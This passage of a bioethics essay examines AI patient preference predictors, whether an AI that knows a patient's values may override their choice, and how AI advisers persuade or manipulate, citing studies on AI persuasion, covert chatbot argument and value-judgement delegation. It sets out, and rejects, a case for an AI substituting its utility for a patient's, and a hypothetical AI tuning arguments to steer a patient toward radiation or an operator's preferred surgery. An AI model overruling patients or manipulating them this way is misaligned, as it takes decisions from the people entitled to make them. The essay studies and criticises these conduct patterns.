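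Starke and Jox also argued that a model cannot understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people do not always reach their preferences by reasoning. A sister, too, may be sure that S would hate the tube without being able to explain how she knows. This reply is good enough if only accuracy matters, but it does not settle whether a surrogate should act on a prediction that nobody can explain.

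The most difficult objection is that a prediction about S cannot be checked. If she dies, nobody can ask her whether it was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions are equally impossible to check. They would test a P4 as researchers already test relatives, by comparing its predictions with what people who still have capacity say about imaginary situations. They would also study people who are close to losing capacity, using only earlier data to predict what these people say shortly before losing it and, where possible, after they recover. This is probably the best test available, but it relies on people's own answers, and healthy people often misjudge how they would feel about being ill.

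### What a predictor should predict

Even a perfectly accurate algorithm may predict the wrong thing. The bioethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno tried to design one for decisions about resuscitation. Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, lists five different things that her group could have trained it to predict. Imagine an 80-year-old man with heart failure who wants resuscitation because he thinks most people survive it. The five could give him different answers:

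| What the algorithm predicts | Likely answer for this man |
|---|---|
| The instruction in his medical record | Resuscitate, because nobody has asked him |
| What he would have said he wanted | Resuscitate |
| What he and his doctor would agree on after discussing it | Perhaps do not resuscitate |
| Whether staff would in fact attempt it | Probably yes |
| What would be best for him, given the likely outcomes | It depends on how he would feel about surviving with brain damage |

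A PPP trained on surveys predicts what people would say they wanted, and many of them are misinformed, so even a perfectly accurate one would reproduce their mistakes. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of people knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to go home. According to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, more people also refused it when doctors explained the odds.

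Mulley and colleagues' definition of a preference diagnosis suggests that a better target is what the patient would choose if fully informed. Researchers could train a predictor on people who had first used a decision aid and passed a test of their understanding. This would cost more than an ordinary survey, and the people who agreed to take part might not be typical. Surrogates would also face a harder question about a man who had firmly but mistakenly believed in resuscitation, because the algorithm would attribute to him a choice he never made.

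Another approach is to predict how patients will rate their own health after treatment. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reviews algorithms that do this for patients who still have capacity, and suggests using the same method for those who lack it. Researchers can check these predictions against patients' actual ratings, but the existing algorithms performed poorly to moderately. Patients who die cannot rate their health, so the method would be least informative about resuscitation. A patient might also report feeling well after a treatment they would have refused on religious grounds.

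Biller-Andorno's group chose a model that requires information about how each patient feels about the possible outcomes, such as surviving with brain damage. This keeps the patient's utilities separate from the medical probabilities, as in the larynx example. But someone has to ask patients about these outcomes while they still have capacity, and hospitals were only beginning to do so.

For patients who can answer, a prediction is most useful as a first guess. An adviser might assume from Mulley's figures that keeping the breast is not a top priority for a woman with breast cancer, and then ask her. If she is one of the 7% for whom it is, she can say so before surgery.

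## Whether knowing a person's values confers authority to decide

A woman with breast cancer can correct an adviser that guesses her priorities wrongly. But suppose the adviser is an AI that has studied years of her messages and choices, and its estimate stays the same after she has corrected it. If such estimates were usually better than what patients said about themselves, someone could argue as follows:

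1. Patients supply the values in a medical decision because they know those values best.
2. An AI could know a patient's values better than the patient does.
3. So the AI should supply them.

In the invented figures for the patient with cancer of the larynx, surgery offers a 60% chance of survival against 40% for radiation, and is better if the patient gives life without natural speech a utility above about 0.67. The patient gives it 0.8 and asks for surgery, which scores 0.48 against 0.40 for radiation. The AI infers from the patient's past that the true utility is 0.6, which would lower surgery's score to 0.36 and make radiation better.

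The patient and the AI agree on every medical fact, but if doctors use the AI's utility, they will give the patient a treatment the patient did not ask for, with a 40% chance of survival instead of 60%. To justify this, someone would have to show both that the AI's figure of 0.6 is better than the patient's 0.8 and that the only reason to ask patients is to learn what they know.

### What "better than the patient" could mean

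We can tell whether an AI diagnoses cancer better than a doctor by comparing their diagnoses with biopsy results. No such test can confirm that a person's utility for an outcome is 0.6, so estimates of utility have to be judged by some other standard.

One possible standard is what the patient endorses later. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss a case based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant although her doctors thought she would soon die without one. She later accepted the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind. Wilkinson and colleagues think that if doctors could be fairly certain a young person would regret a decision, this would count against following it, though not decisively. Others answer that people have "a right to be wrong", and that a decision should be judged by how well informed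 and well considered it was when the person made it.

Even if regret matters, it is a poor test of who knows the patient's values better, because the treatment can affect what the patient later endorses. The larynx patient may get used to an artificial voice after surgery and be glad to be alive, or may be glad to have kept the natural voice after radiation. Either treatment would then seem to confirm the values that favoured it. Wilkinson and colleagues list such self-reinforcing preferences among the difficulties for their proposal. A survey of regret would also leave out patients who had died, making the more dangerous treatment look better than it was.

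Another standard is what the patient would choose if fully informed. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adapts an example from John Stuart Mill in which someone is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable, and there is no time to find an interpreter to warn them. It seems permissible to hold them back, because they would have agreed if they had known. But the larynx patient has time and can understand a warning. If the AI's figure is lower because the patient has underestimated how hard it is to live without a natural voice, the AI can say so, and the patient can meet someone who lives that way. The patient's choice after that is the closest anyone will get to a fully informed one.

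The AI might instead claim to know what would make the patient's life go best. This requires a view about what makes a life good. People disagree about that, and control over one's own life may be part of the answer. Enoch has argued elsewhere that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better for being autonomous. In the larynx example, radiation is better by only 0.04 even if the AI's figure is correct. If losing the decision makes the patient's life worse by more than that, surgery was the better option.

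Finally, the AI's figure might fit the rest of the patient's life better than the patient's own figure does. Suppose the patient once turned down a promotion to keep singing in a choir, and has often told friends that losing the power of speech would be unbearable. It would be useful to remind the patient of this, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the patient's figure is wrong or the patient's values have changed. The choir may matter less now that the patient has children, or the threat of death may have changed what the patient cares about. The inconsistency may also come from how the question was asked. For the men questioned by Stiggelbout and colleagues, changing the method moved one utility by almost as much as the difference between the patient's figure and the AI's.

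### Scoring the AI against the patient's own answers

In practice, researchers avoid these difficulties by comparing a model's predictions with what people say they want. This is a reasonable way to compare models' predictions with relatives', but it cannot easily show that a model's prediction is more accurate than the patient's own answer, because it treats that answer as correct. If the patient says 0.8 and the model predicts 0.6, the difference counts as the model's error.

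A model could pass one version of this test. Suppose a patient has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but reports it correctly only 90% of the time, because of tiredness or haste. Two of the patient's answers, given on different days, will then match 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that correctly predicted the patient's settled view would match any given answer 90% of the time, so it would predict the patient's second answer better than the first answer did. The simulations in the interview study by Park and colleagues fell well short of this, matching people's answers less often than people matched their own earlier answers. If a model did succeed, that would show that one hasty answer is unreliable, and the obvious remedy would be to ask the patient again.

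High accuracy overall also says little about who is right when the patient and the AI disagree. Suppose patients report their own preference between two treatments correctly 95% of the time, an AI predicts it correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI will be right and the patient wrong in 45, and the patient will be right and the AI wrong in 95. The AI is therefore right in only about a third of their disagreements. In the larynx example, it would need to be right in at least two-thirds. If q is the probability that the true utility is 0.6 and not 0.8, its expected value is

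0.8 − 0.2 × q

This falls below the threshold of 0.67 only when q exceeds about two-thirds. Until someone has shown that an AI performs this well in disagreements, a hospital that cared only about outcomes should still follow the patient.

### Overruling a patient with statistics

The second premise could still come true, and Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines a case that helps in considering what would follow. A patient has written an advance directive, a document setting out what treatment they want if they lose capacity. It refuses extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances that have now arisen. The hospital's ethics board recommends giving the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with the patient's characteristics prefer it. Sharadin stresses that nobody has proposed using a predictor in this way.

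The board's reasoning is better than it looks. Among a million people with these characteristics, 999,400 want the care and 600 do not. If 99% of each group state their preference correctly, 9,994 people will refuse the care by mistake and 594 will refuse it correctly. About 94% of the people whose directives refuse the care therefore want it, so the board would probably give this patient what they want by overruling their directive.

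Sharadin nevertheless sometimes thinks that the patient has a real complaint, and compares it with a puzzle from American law. A blue bus hits a car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses, but a somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to its only competitor. The Blue Bus Company was probably responsible, which is all a civil claimant has to show. Yet most American courts would not hold the company liable without some evidence about that particular bus. Sharadin concludes that anyone who thinks the courts are right should also be troubled by predictions based only on what similar patients want.

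The comparison leaves out that a patient who signs a directive makes a decision as well as reporting a fact. The witness to the accident only reports a fact, and has no right to determine which company owned the bus. Sharadin finds it odd that a patient might want the directive followed for its own sake, like insisting on finishing a plate of disliked food at a buffet with endless choices. But even a patient without that wish can object that the board had no right to decide.

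### Whose decision it is

Mill thought people should run their own lives partly because they usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. He also held that others may use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others". According to the commentary *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023), that principle has become almost axiomatic in bioethics. If the principle depended entirely on people's knowledge of themselves, it would lose force as AI systems improved, but the President's Commission's argument from respect for the patient would not.

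*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) explains this kind of respect through two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob has had a stroke but understands his situation, and refuses the operation because he thinks it is not worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, believes conspiracy theories about his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions. In both cases, the right decision may be not to operate, because the patient does not want the operation.

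The reason works differently in each case. Carl's surrogate has to judge what is good for him and may conclude that forcing an operation on him would do more harm than good. Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive" in that case, meaning it outweighs everything else that bears on his good. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", because his refusal settles the matter without weighing. If Bob's doctor weighed his refusal against the benefits of the tube and then announced a decision to respect it, Bob could reply, "It was not your decision to make!" The doctor would have done what Bob wanted, and because Bob wanted it, but would still have treated the decision as the doctor's own.

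An AI could make the same mistake even if its predictions were perfect. Suppose it correctly infers that the larynx patient gives life without natural speech a utility of 0.8, and the hospital books surgery without asking the patient. The patient gets the right operation but didn't get to decide.

Groll also distinguishes authority about what is true from authority about what to do. A competent patient's refusal keeps its force even if the doctor knows that no good will come of it, whereas an expert's claim loses its force if there is independent proof that it is false. Knowledge alone does not confer authority about what to do. For example, a friend who knows for certain which candidate someone will vote for still may not fill in the ballot. The second premise could at most make an AI an authority on what the patient values, but the conclusion requires authority about what to do.

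In their book on deciding for patients who lack capacity, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made a similar distinction about advance directives. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes their view that a competent patient's informed choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". A directive may be evidence of what the patient wants, but it is also the patient's decision about what doctors may do. Even if a prediction is better evidence of what the patient wants, it cannot cancel that decision.

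Defenders of the original argument still have a good reply. Groll leaves open whether patients have this authority because giving it to them does good overall. If that is the reason, nobody should question a patient's authority in individual cases, but a society might reconsider the general rule once it had predictors that were reliably better than patients. Those who think the authority rests on respect would see no reason to reconsider the rule.

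### Deep values and the last word

Enoch distinguishes two ideas that writers on autonomy often treat as the same. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments, while sovereignty means having the last say over matters that are one's own. Enoch gives the example of a daughter who worries about her father's health and refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, because the decision is his.

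The difference matters for hypothetical consent, which is the consent a person would have given under other conditions. Enoch compares two patients who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. The other refuses out of an anxiety he does not identify with and would like to be rid of. Giving either of them the transfusion violates sovereignty, but giving it to the Christian Scientist is worse because it also goes against her deepest commitments. If the anxious patient were unconscious, the fact that he would agree without the anxiety could help justify the transfusion. While he is awake and refusing, that fact does not give anyone else the authority to decide.

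An AI that knew a patient's deep commitments better than the patient did would therefore be an expert on non-alienation. In Enoch's example, a composer seems to have made a mistake in a score. A musician who corrects it in her absence may be doing what she wanted. But if she is present and insists that it is not a mistake, the musician might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but could not claim to be respecting her authority over the score. An AI that chose radiation for the larynx patient in the name of the patient's true self would be in the same position as that musician.

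A patient can also decide against a deep commitment. Enoch imagines a sincere Christian Scientist who gives in to fear of death and asks for a transfusion. An AI that had read everything this patient ever wrote might be right about the patient's deepest values and so predict a refusal. Enoch thinks doctors clearly should give the transfusion, though he allows that this may partly be because the patient has such good reasons to go on living.

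Enoch does not settle whether sovereignty or living by one's own commitments is more basic. The salt example suggests that sovereignty matters in its own right, since the father has a complaint even though none of his commitments is at stake. If sovereignty instead matters only because people who control their lives usually live by their own commitments, an AI that could protect those commitments without leaving people in control would weaken the case for control.

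### When outcomes matter more than control

In 1995 the philosopher Julian Savulescu, later one of the inventors of the P4, argued that doctors should not only supply facts but also form a view, all things considered, of what is best for the patient, and argue for it. He wrote that patients sometimes judge their own good badly and sometimes make choices that do not express their autonomy. He called his position "rational, non-interventional paternalism". Such a doctor would tell the larynx patient that surgery was a mistake and explain why, but would not withhold it if the patient remained unconvinced.

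Madder, an anaesthetist, replied in *Existential autonomy* that patients must make their own decisions to be fully autonomous. Madder wanted doctors to say which course was medically best, but otherwise to help patients choose rather than choose for them. Both Madder and Savulescu leave the final choice to the patient, so their positions are closer than they sound. Under Savulescu's view, an AI could challenge the patient's 0.8 but not replace it.

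To reach the argument's conclusion, someone has to hold that outcomes matter more than control. Suppose that 1,000 patients give life without natural speech a utility of 0.8, the AI puts it at 0.6 for all of them, and the AI is right about 900. If all of them have the surgery they asked for, the total utility is

900 × 0.36 + 100 × 0.48 = 372

If the hospital gives all 1,000 patients radiation, the total is 1,000 × 0.40, or 400. The gain of 28 is equivalent to saving 28 people who would then live in full health, so someone who cares about patients' welfare cannot dismiss it.

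But surgery would leave 600 of these patients alive, and radiation only 400. The hospital would be accepting 200 more deaths, among people who had asked for the safer treatment, because a program had concluded that they did not mean it. And it could get the same benefit without overruling anyone. If the AI explained its evidence and persuaded 700 of the 900 mistaken patients to switch, while the other 100 kept to their choice, the total would again be 400:

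700 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.36 + 100 × 0.48 = 400

Patients who still say 0.8 after hearing the evidence are also more likely to be right than they were before hearing it. Some will still be mistaken, and respecting their decisions will leave them worse off. The case for sovereignty is that patients are entitled to accept that loss for themselves.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Critics of the patient preference predictor (PPP) have argued that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect the patient. According to Earp and colleagues, the philosopher Stephen John holds in effect that a decision made for someone who has lost capacity should rest only on reasons and evidence the patient would have accepted. A woman might refuse tube feeding because she has watched a friend live that way. A PPP might correctly predict her refusal from the facts that she is 80 and lives alone, but those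 facts were not among her reasons.

Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands that relatives understand a patient's reasons. If a grandfather has said that he would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, his family can respect his wish without knowing why he holds it. This is a fair objection to requiring such understanding of every surrogate. But the family is passing on what the grandfather said, and he may have said it so that they would act on it, whereas a predictor that infers the same wish from his age or his old emails is not relaying an instruction from him.

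The P4 avoids part of John's objection because it would learn from the patient's own records. Marchegiani reports another objection, from the bioethicist Marco Annoni, that autonomy also involves taking part in the decision. The P4's inventors accept this and, according to Funer and Hempeler, now say that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and involves more than satisfying preferences. This concession is sensible, but it means even a perfect P4 would provide only some of what a patient gets by deciding.

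The philosopher Jakob Mainz made a different objection, that many people also care about how others work out what they want. A patient might accept a prediction based on interviews with her doctor but hate the idea of a program reading her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let patients exclude some kinds of data or refuse a P4 entirely. This works for patients who are asked before they lose the capacity to decide. Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 might infer such preferences from a patient's records, but a patient who objects to a program reading her posts is unlikely to be reassured by one that reads them to work out whether she would mind.

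Most people do not seem to object to prediction as such. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. These figures are a good reason to offer predictors, but also to ask people first whether they want one used.

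### Asking an AI to decide

A competent patient may not want to make the decision. Suppose the larynx patient says to the AI, "You know me better than I do, so you choose." *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, points out that respect for autonomy gives capable patients wide freedom over how they make decisions, and that they may even flip a coin to choose between two treatments.

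Doctors may follow the result of a coin flip if the patient chose to decide that way, even though the result has nothing to do with the patient's values. An AI's extensive information about those values is a good reason to use it instead of a coin, but its choice also has no authority without the patient's permission.

Sandman and Munthe hold that a patient who hands a decision to a doctor must be informed, act voluntarily and be able to take the decision back. The same conditions apply when the decision goes to an AI. To be informed, the larynx patient should know that the AI may use a utility of 0.6 where the patient said 0.8, and that this would mean a lower chance of survival. The doctor should then tell the patient what the AI chose before anyone acts on it. A patient who dreads the choice may learn from that reaction what they want, as people sometimes do when a coin toss disappoints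 them, and can still reject it.

### Authorising a predictor in advance

Patients can also delegate decisions they will not be able to take back. Earp and colleagues want people to say, while they still have capacity, whether doctors may use a P4, what data it may draw on and how much weight it should have against relatives' views. Rid and Wendler, as summarised by Funer and Hempeler, described three levels of weight for the PPP. Its prediction could be a starting point for discussion, a weak default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values.

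Such an authorisation would change Sharadin's case. If the patient had written, "Follow the predictor if it is surer of my wishes than I was", the ethics board would be following the patient's instruction if it overruled the rest of the directive. Without that instruction, the specific refusal should stand.

But agreeing to use a predictor is a much less specific and informed decision than refusing a treatment. Someone who agrees at 50 to let a P4 decide has not considered tube feeding at 80, and cannot know what the program will infer from the 30 years of emails in between. To reduce this problem, other writers have suggested that the P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, and the patient could correct it before signing. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion. Signing would make the directive the patient's own decision, but only if the patient had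 read the draft carefully, and most people do not read consent forms carefully.

### Patients who cannot decide

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when someone has to make an important decision about their treatment, according to Funer and Hempeler, and most people have left no directive. An unconscious patient cannot exercise sovereignty, but others can still avoid treating the patient in ways that conflict with the patient's commitments, so it matters a great deal who knows those commitments best. The three-premise argument is much stronger for these patients, because acting on a good prediction would not override any decision of theirs.

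*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, found widely varying attitudes to this use of AI. Its discussion suggests that predicting a patient's wishes will seem futile to doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty, and useful to those who think of it as living by one's own values. It adds that the first group should find relatives' guesses just as futile. If a daughter's prediction is acceptable, a program's prediction cannot be wrong merely because the patient is not deciding.

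The daughter may still have a better claim to decide. Her father may have wanted her to, whether or not she would guess correctly, and she can answer for the decision afterwards. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one favoured predictors, though as the paper's subtitle puts it, "I Should Decide How They Are Used". But patients' support for keeping relatives in charge has limits. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they had learned how often surrogates do not know what patients want.

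Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to give a well-performing algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no relatives or friends to do so. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin 2019) raises a problem that would remain even if the algorithm performed well. Its designers have to choose which facts about the patient to include and how much weight to give each, and several sets of choices may be equally reasonable. If one model predicts that the patient would accept a ventilator and an equally good one predicts a refusal, whoever picked the model has made the decision. A doctor or court that consulted both would at least know that the answer was in doubt, and could be asked to justify the choice.

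For someone like Carl, who has never had capacity, there is no earlier choice or competent set of values to reconstruct. A program's prediction of what a competent Carl would want would be about someone who never existed. His present wishes still count as part of his good. If he needed dialysis several times a week and fought the nurses every time, his surrogate might reasonably conclude that the treatment was worse for him than the disease. An AI could help by estimating how he would react to dialysis, but the surrogate would still have to decide whether the extra months were worth it to him.

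## Advice that changes what a person values

The AI that puts the larynx patient's utility at 0.6 can persuade the patient, who puts it at 0.8, to say 0.6 and ask for radiation, without any authority to overrule them. The patient still states the values, as the division of labour requires, but those values came from the adviser. The division protects patients only if advisers do not change patients' values, and even a careful doctor may change them.

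### Four kinds of influence

An adviser can influence a patient in at least four ways. In each example below, an adviser who favours radiation is speaking to the larynx patient, who has asked for surgery.

| Kind of influence | What the adviser does | What the adviser might say |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Puts into words what the patient already seems to value, and asks whether that is right | "You turned down a promotion to keep singing, so does your voice matter more to you than you've said?" |
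| Rational persuasion | Gives a reason to value something more or less, which the patient can examine and reject | "I think you should give your voice more weight, because you'd miss it whenever you talked to your children." |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear, without giving a reason or removing an option | "I've booked you in for radiation on Tuesday, but you can switch to surgery if you like." |
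| Manipulation | Deceives the patient, or uses a feeling such as guilt to stop them thinking clearly | "If you lose your voice, your children will feel they've lost you anyway." |

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. Manipulation probably includes more than deception. The remark about the children would be manipulative even if it were partly true, provided the adviser chose it because guilt would make the patient stop thinking about the survival odds.

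A nudge may change a patient's choice without changing their values. A patient who keeps the Tuesday appointment because rearranging it is a bother may care about their voice as much as before. Describing the odds as survival or as deaths can work the same way, and so can a list of treatments. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* points out that a list seems to offer patients a choice but can constrain it if the doctor signals a preference or rules out options while presenting it.

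The same question can be interpretation or manipulation, depending on the adviser's purpose. The question about singing is interpretation if the adviser wants to know the answer. But suppose the adviser has also read that the patient would put up with almost anything to see the children grow up, and leaves that out to steer the patient towards radiation. The question is then manipulative, even though everything in it is true.

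### One model with two uses

To interpret a patient well, an adviser needs to know them well, and the same knowledge shows which argument would move them. Suppose an AI has learned from the larynx patient's messages that they love singing, want to see their children grow up and hate letting people down. An AI built to understand the patient would use this to estimate utilities, compare the expected utility of surgery and radiation, and check the result with the patient. An AI built to get the patient to choose radiation would use it to estimate

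P(patient chooses radiation | argument)

for everything it could say, and then pick the argument with the highest probability. This might be 15% if the AI gave only the survival figures, 25% if it talked about quality of life in general, and 55% if it reminded the patient of the choir and never mentioned the children. If the AI's operator earned more from surgery, the same model could be used to find the best argument for surgery, which might be to mention the children and never the choir. The patient would probably feel well understood in either conversation.

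Some evidence suggests that tailoring arguments to the listener adds little. In an experiment with political messages, researchers found no sign that AI messages tailored to the recipient were much more persuasive than a single generic message. But the result may not hold for an adviser with access to years of a person's private messages, which are much more useful for tailoring than a few facts about a stranger.

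### What a doctor's recommendation can do

Doctors can change patients' choices without knowing what those patients value. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2002), Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues gave 102 volunteers an online questionnaire about imaginary treatment decisions. In each case, one option was obviously better for the patient's health, and a doctor recommended it, advised against it or, as a baseline, made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly affected people's choices, and when the doctor advised against the healthier option, people moved away from it.

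This is good evidence that advice influences choices, but weaker evidence that it influences values. A volunteer may have assumed that the doctor knew something the questionnaire left out, which would be sensible for a real patient to think.

A preference-sensitive decision is a better test because the doctor's knowledge does less to settle it. In a later experiment, 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis said which of two drugs they would prefer in an imaginary case. A fictitious doctor then recommended the other one. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis followed the doctor's advice. Those who did were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice, which suggests that many had changed their choice without changing what they wanted.

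Sometimes people's preferences change too. In another experiment, people who heard which treatment a doctor favoured came to prefer it slightly more. Neither their understanding of the options nor their trust in the doctor changed significantly, so they had apparently learned nothing that would justify the shift.

Real patients also follow recommendations that conflict with their preferences. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) studied 257 men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. According to a summary in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, the urologist's recommendation influenced a man's treatment more than his own preference did. The recommendation depended mainly on the man's age and biopsy results, not on his attitudes. Age and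 biopsy results are proper medical reasons for favouring a treatment, so some of these men may have been right to defer, but recommendations that took so little account of what the men wanted are harder to defend.

Some doctors steer patients for reasons that have little to do with the patient. In interviews for *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for urinary incontinence, the more strongly doctors preferred a treatment, the more they tried to steer women towards it. They preferred it sometimes on medical grounds and sometimes because they liked performing it. The doctors asked women which treatment they preferred but hardly ever asked why, often because the women had already explained.

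### How persuasive AI has become

AI systems can now persuade people more effectively than professional persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did.

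In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more and those who talked to a canvasser about 7p more.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivered. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's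 claims were false.

A chatbot that slips its arguments into ordinary conversation has much less effect than one that argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

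Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring in medicine, because a patient who asks an AI whether to have surgery has started the conversation, wants to hear arguments and may return to it every evening until the operation.

All of these experiments concern politics and donations, not treatment. Patients have far more at stake than someone discussing a policy with a stranger, and may resist arguments they would otherwise accept. But many patients have no settled view of a treatment they first heard of last week, and they may be too frightened or tired to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, such as a doctor messaging a patient.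 Researchers would need to run similar experiments on treatment choices to find out whether the results apply to patients.

### Handing value judgements to a chatbot

A person can also adopt an AI's values by asking for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers use the term "value judgment distortion" for cases where a person's value judgements stop being true to their own values. Conversations rarely reveal a person's own values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user delegates moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI.

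A language model graded each conversation that passed an initial screening:

- **None:** the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion on values but keep the authority to decide.
- **Moderate:** users regularly rely on the AI to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** users hand over moral judgement systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

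Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for value judgment distortion. The researchers also combined this measure with two others, for distorted beliefs and for actions delegated to the AI, and counted moderate cases as well as severe ones. On that wider count, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness showed some potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

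These figures measure the potential for harm rather than proven harm. The researchers looked for signs, such as later regret, that users had actually made judgements at odds with their own values, and detected no such cases. They probably missed some, since a user who regrets following the AI may never return to say so. The grading was also fairly coarse. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

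The definition also fits treatment decisions imperfectly. It could include a patient who knowingly asks an AI to choose, even though that may be legitimate delegation. It could also miss a patient whom the AI had argued out of valuing their voice, if the patient never appeared to hand over any judgement.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some of these users may have wanted to defer to the AI. Even so, patients' satisfaction does not show that an adviser has left their values alone, and training a system to earn such ratings might make the problem worse.

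### Why an adviser might be right to change values

Defenders of the deliberative model would say that a good adviser should sometimes change what a patient values. For example, a widower who keeps falling might refuse help at home because he thinks needing it is shameful. A nurse tells him that he looked after his wife for years and never thought less of her for needing him. If he then sees accepting help differently, the nurse has changed his values, and few people would call that an imposition.

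Advisers may be unable to avoid influencing the people they advise. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations in which people gave their opinion on a scale from −5 to 5. One AI argued that matters had gone too far, another argued that they had not gone far enough, and a third had no instructions to argue for either side. The third still moved opinion by 0.37 points, compared with 0.38 for the first.

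Information can change minds without any intention to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. The researchers detected no difference between this effect and that of an AI told to persuade. Conspiracy theories concern facts rather than values, but a patient who learns what life is like with an artificial voice may also change what they care about. A rule against ever causing such changes would prevent advisers from informing patients properly.

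Sharma and colleagues take a stricter view. They think each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned". This is a convincing objection to an AI substituting its judgement for the user's, but not to an AI arguing with the user, since people discover what they value partly by arguing with others. The nurse gave the widower a reason, and he could have answered that caring for a wife is different.

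The deliberative model has a more serious difficulty when the adviser is an AI. It relies on discussion to favour better reasons, so that patients who change their minds usually end up with a better view. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people changed their views more when they heard more claims, and were bad at telling true claims from false ones. If the larynx patient gives in after the AI has made forty points about the importance of speech, that shows little about how much speech should matter to them. A friend who made two points and then listened might have given the patient a better chance to think.

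### Disclosure

To tell legitimate influence from imposition, one can ask whether the influence would still work if the adviser explained it. If the adviser who booked the Tuesday appointment said that radiation seemed to suit the patient better, the patient might well keep the booking. But mentioning the children would probably stop working if the adviser admitted doing it because guilt works on the patient.

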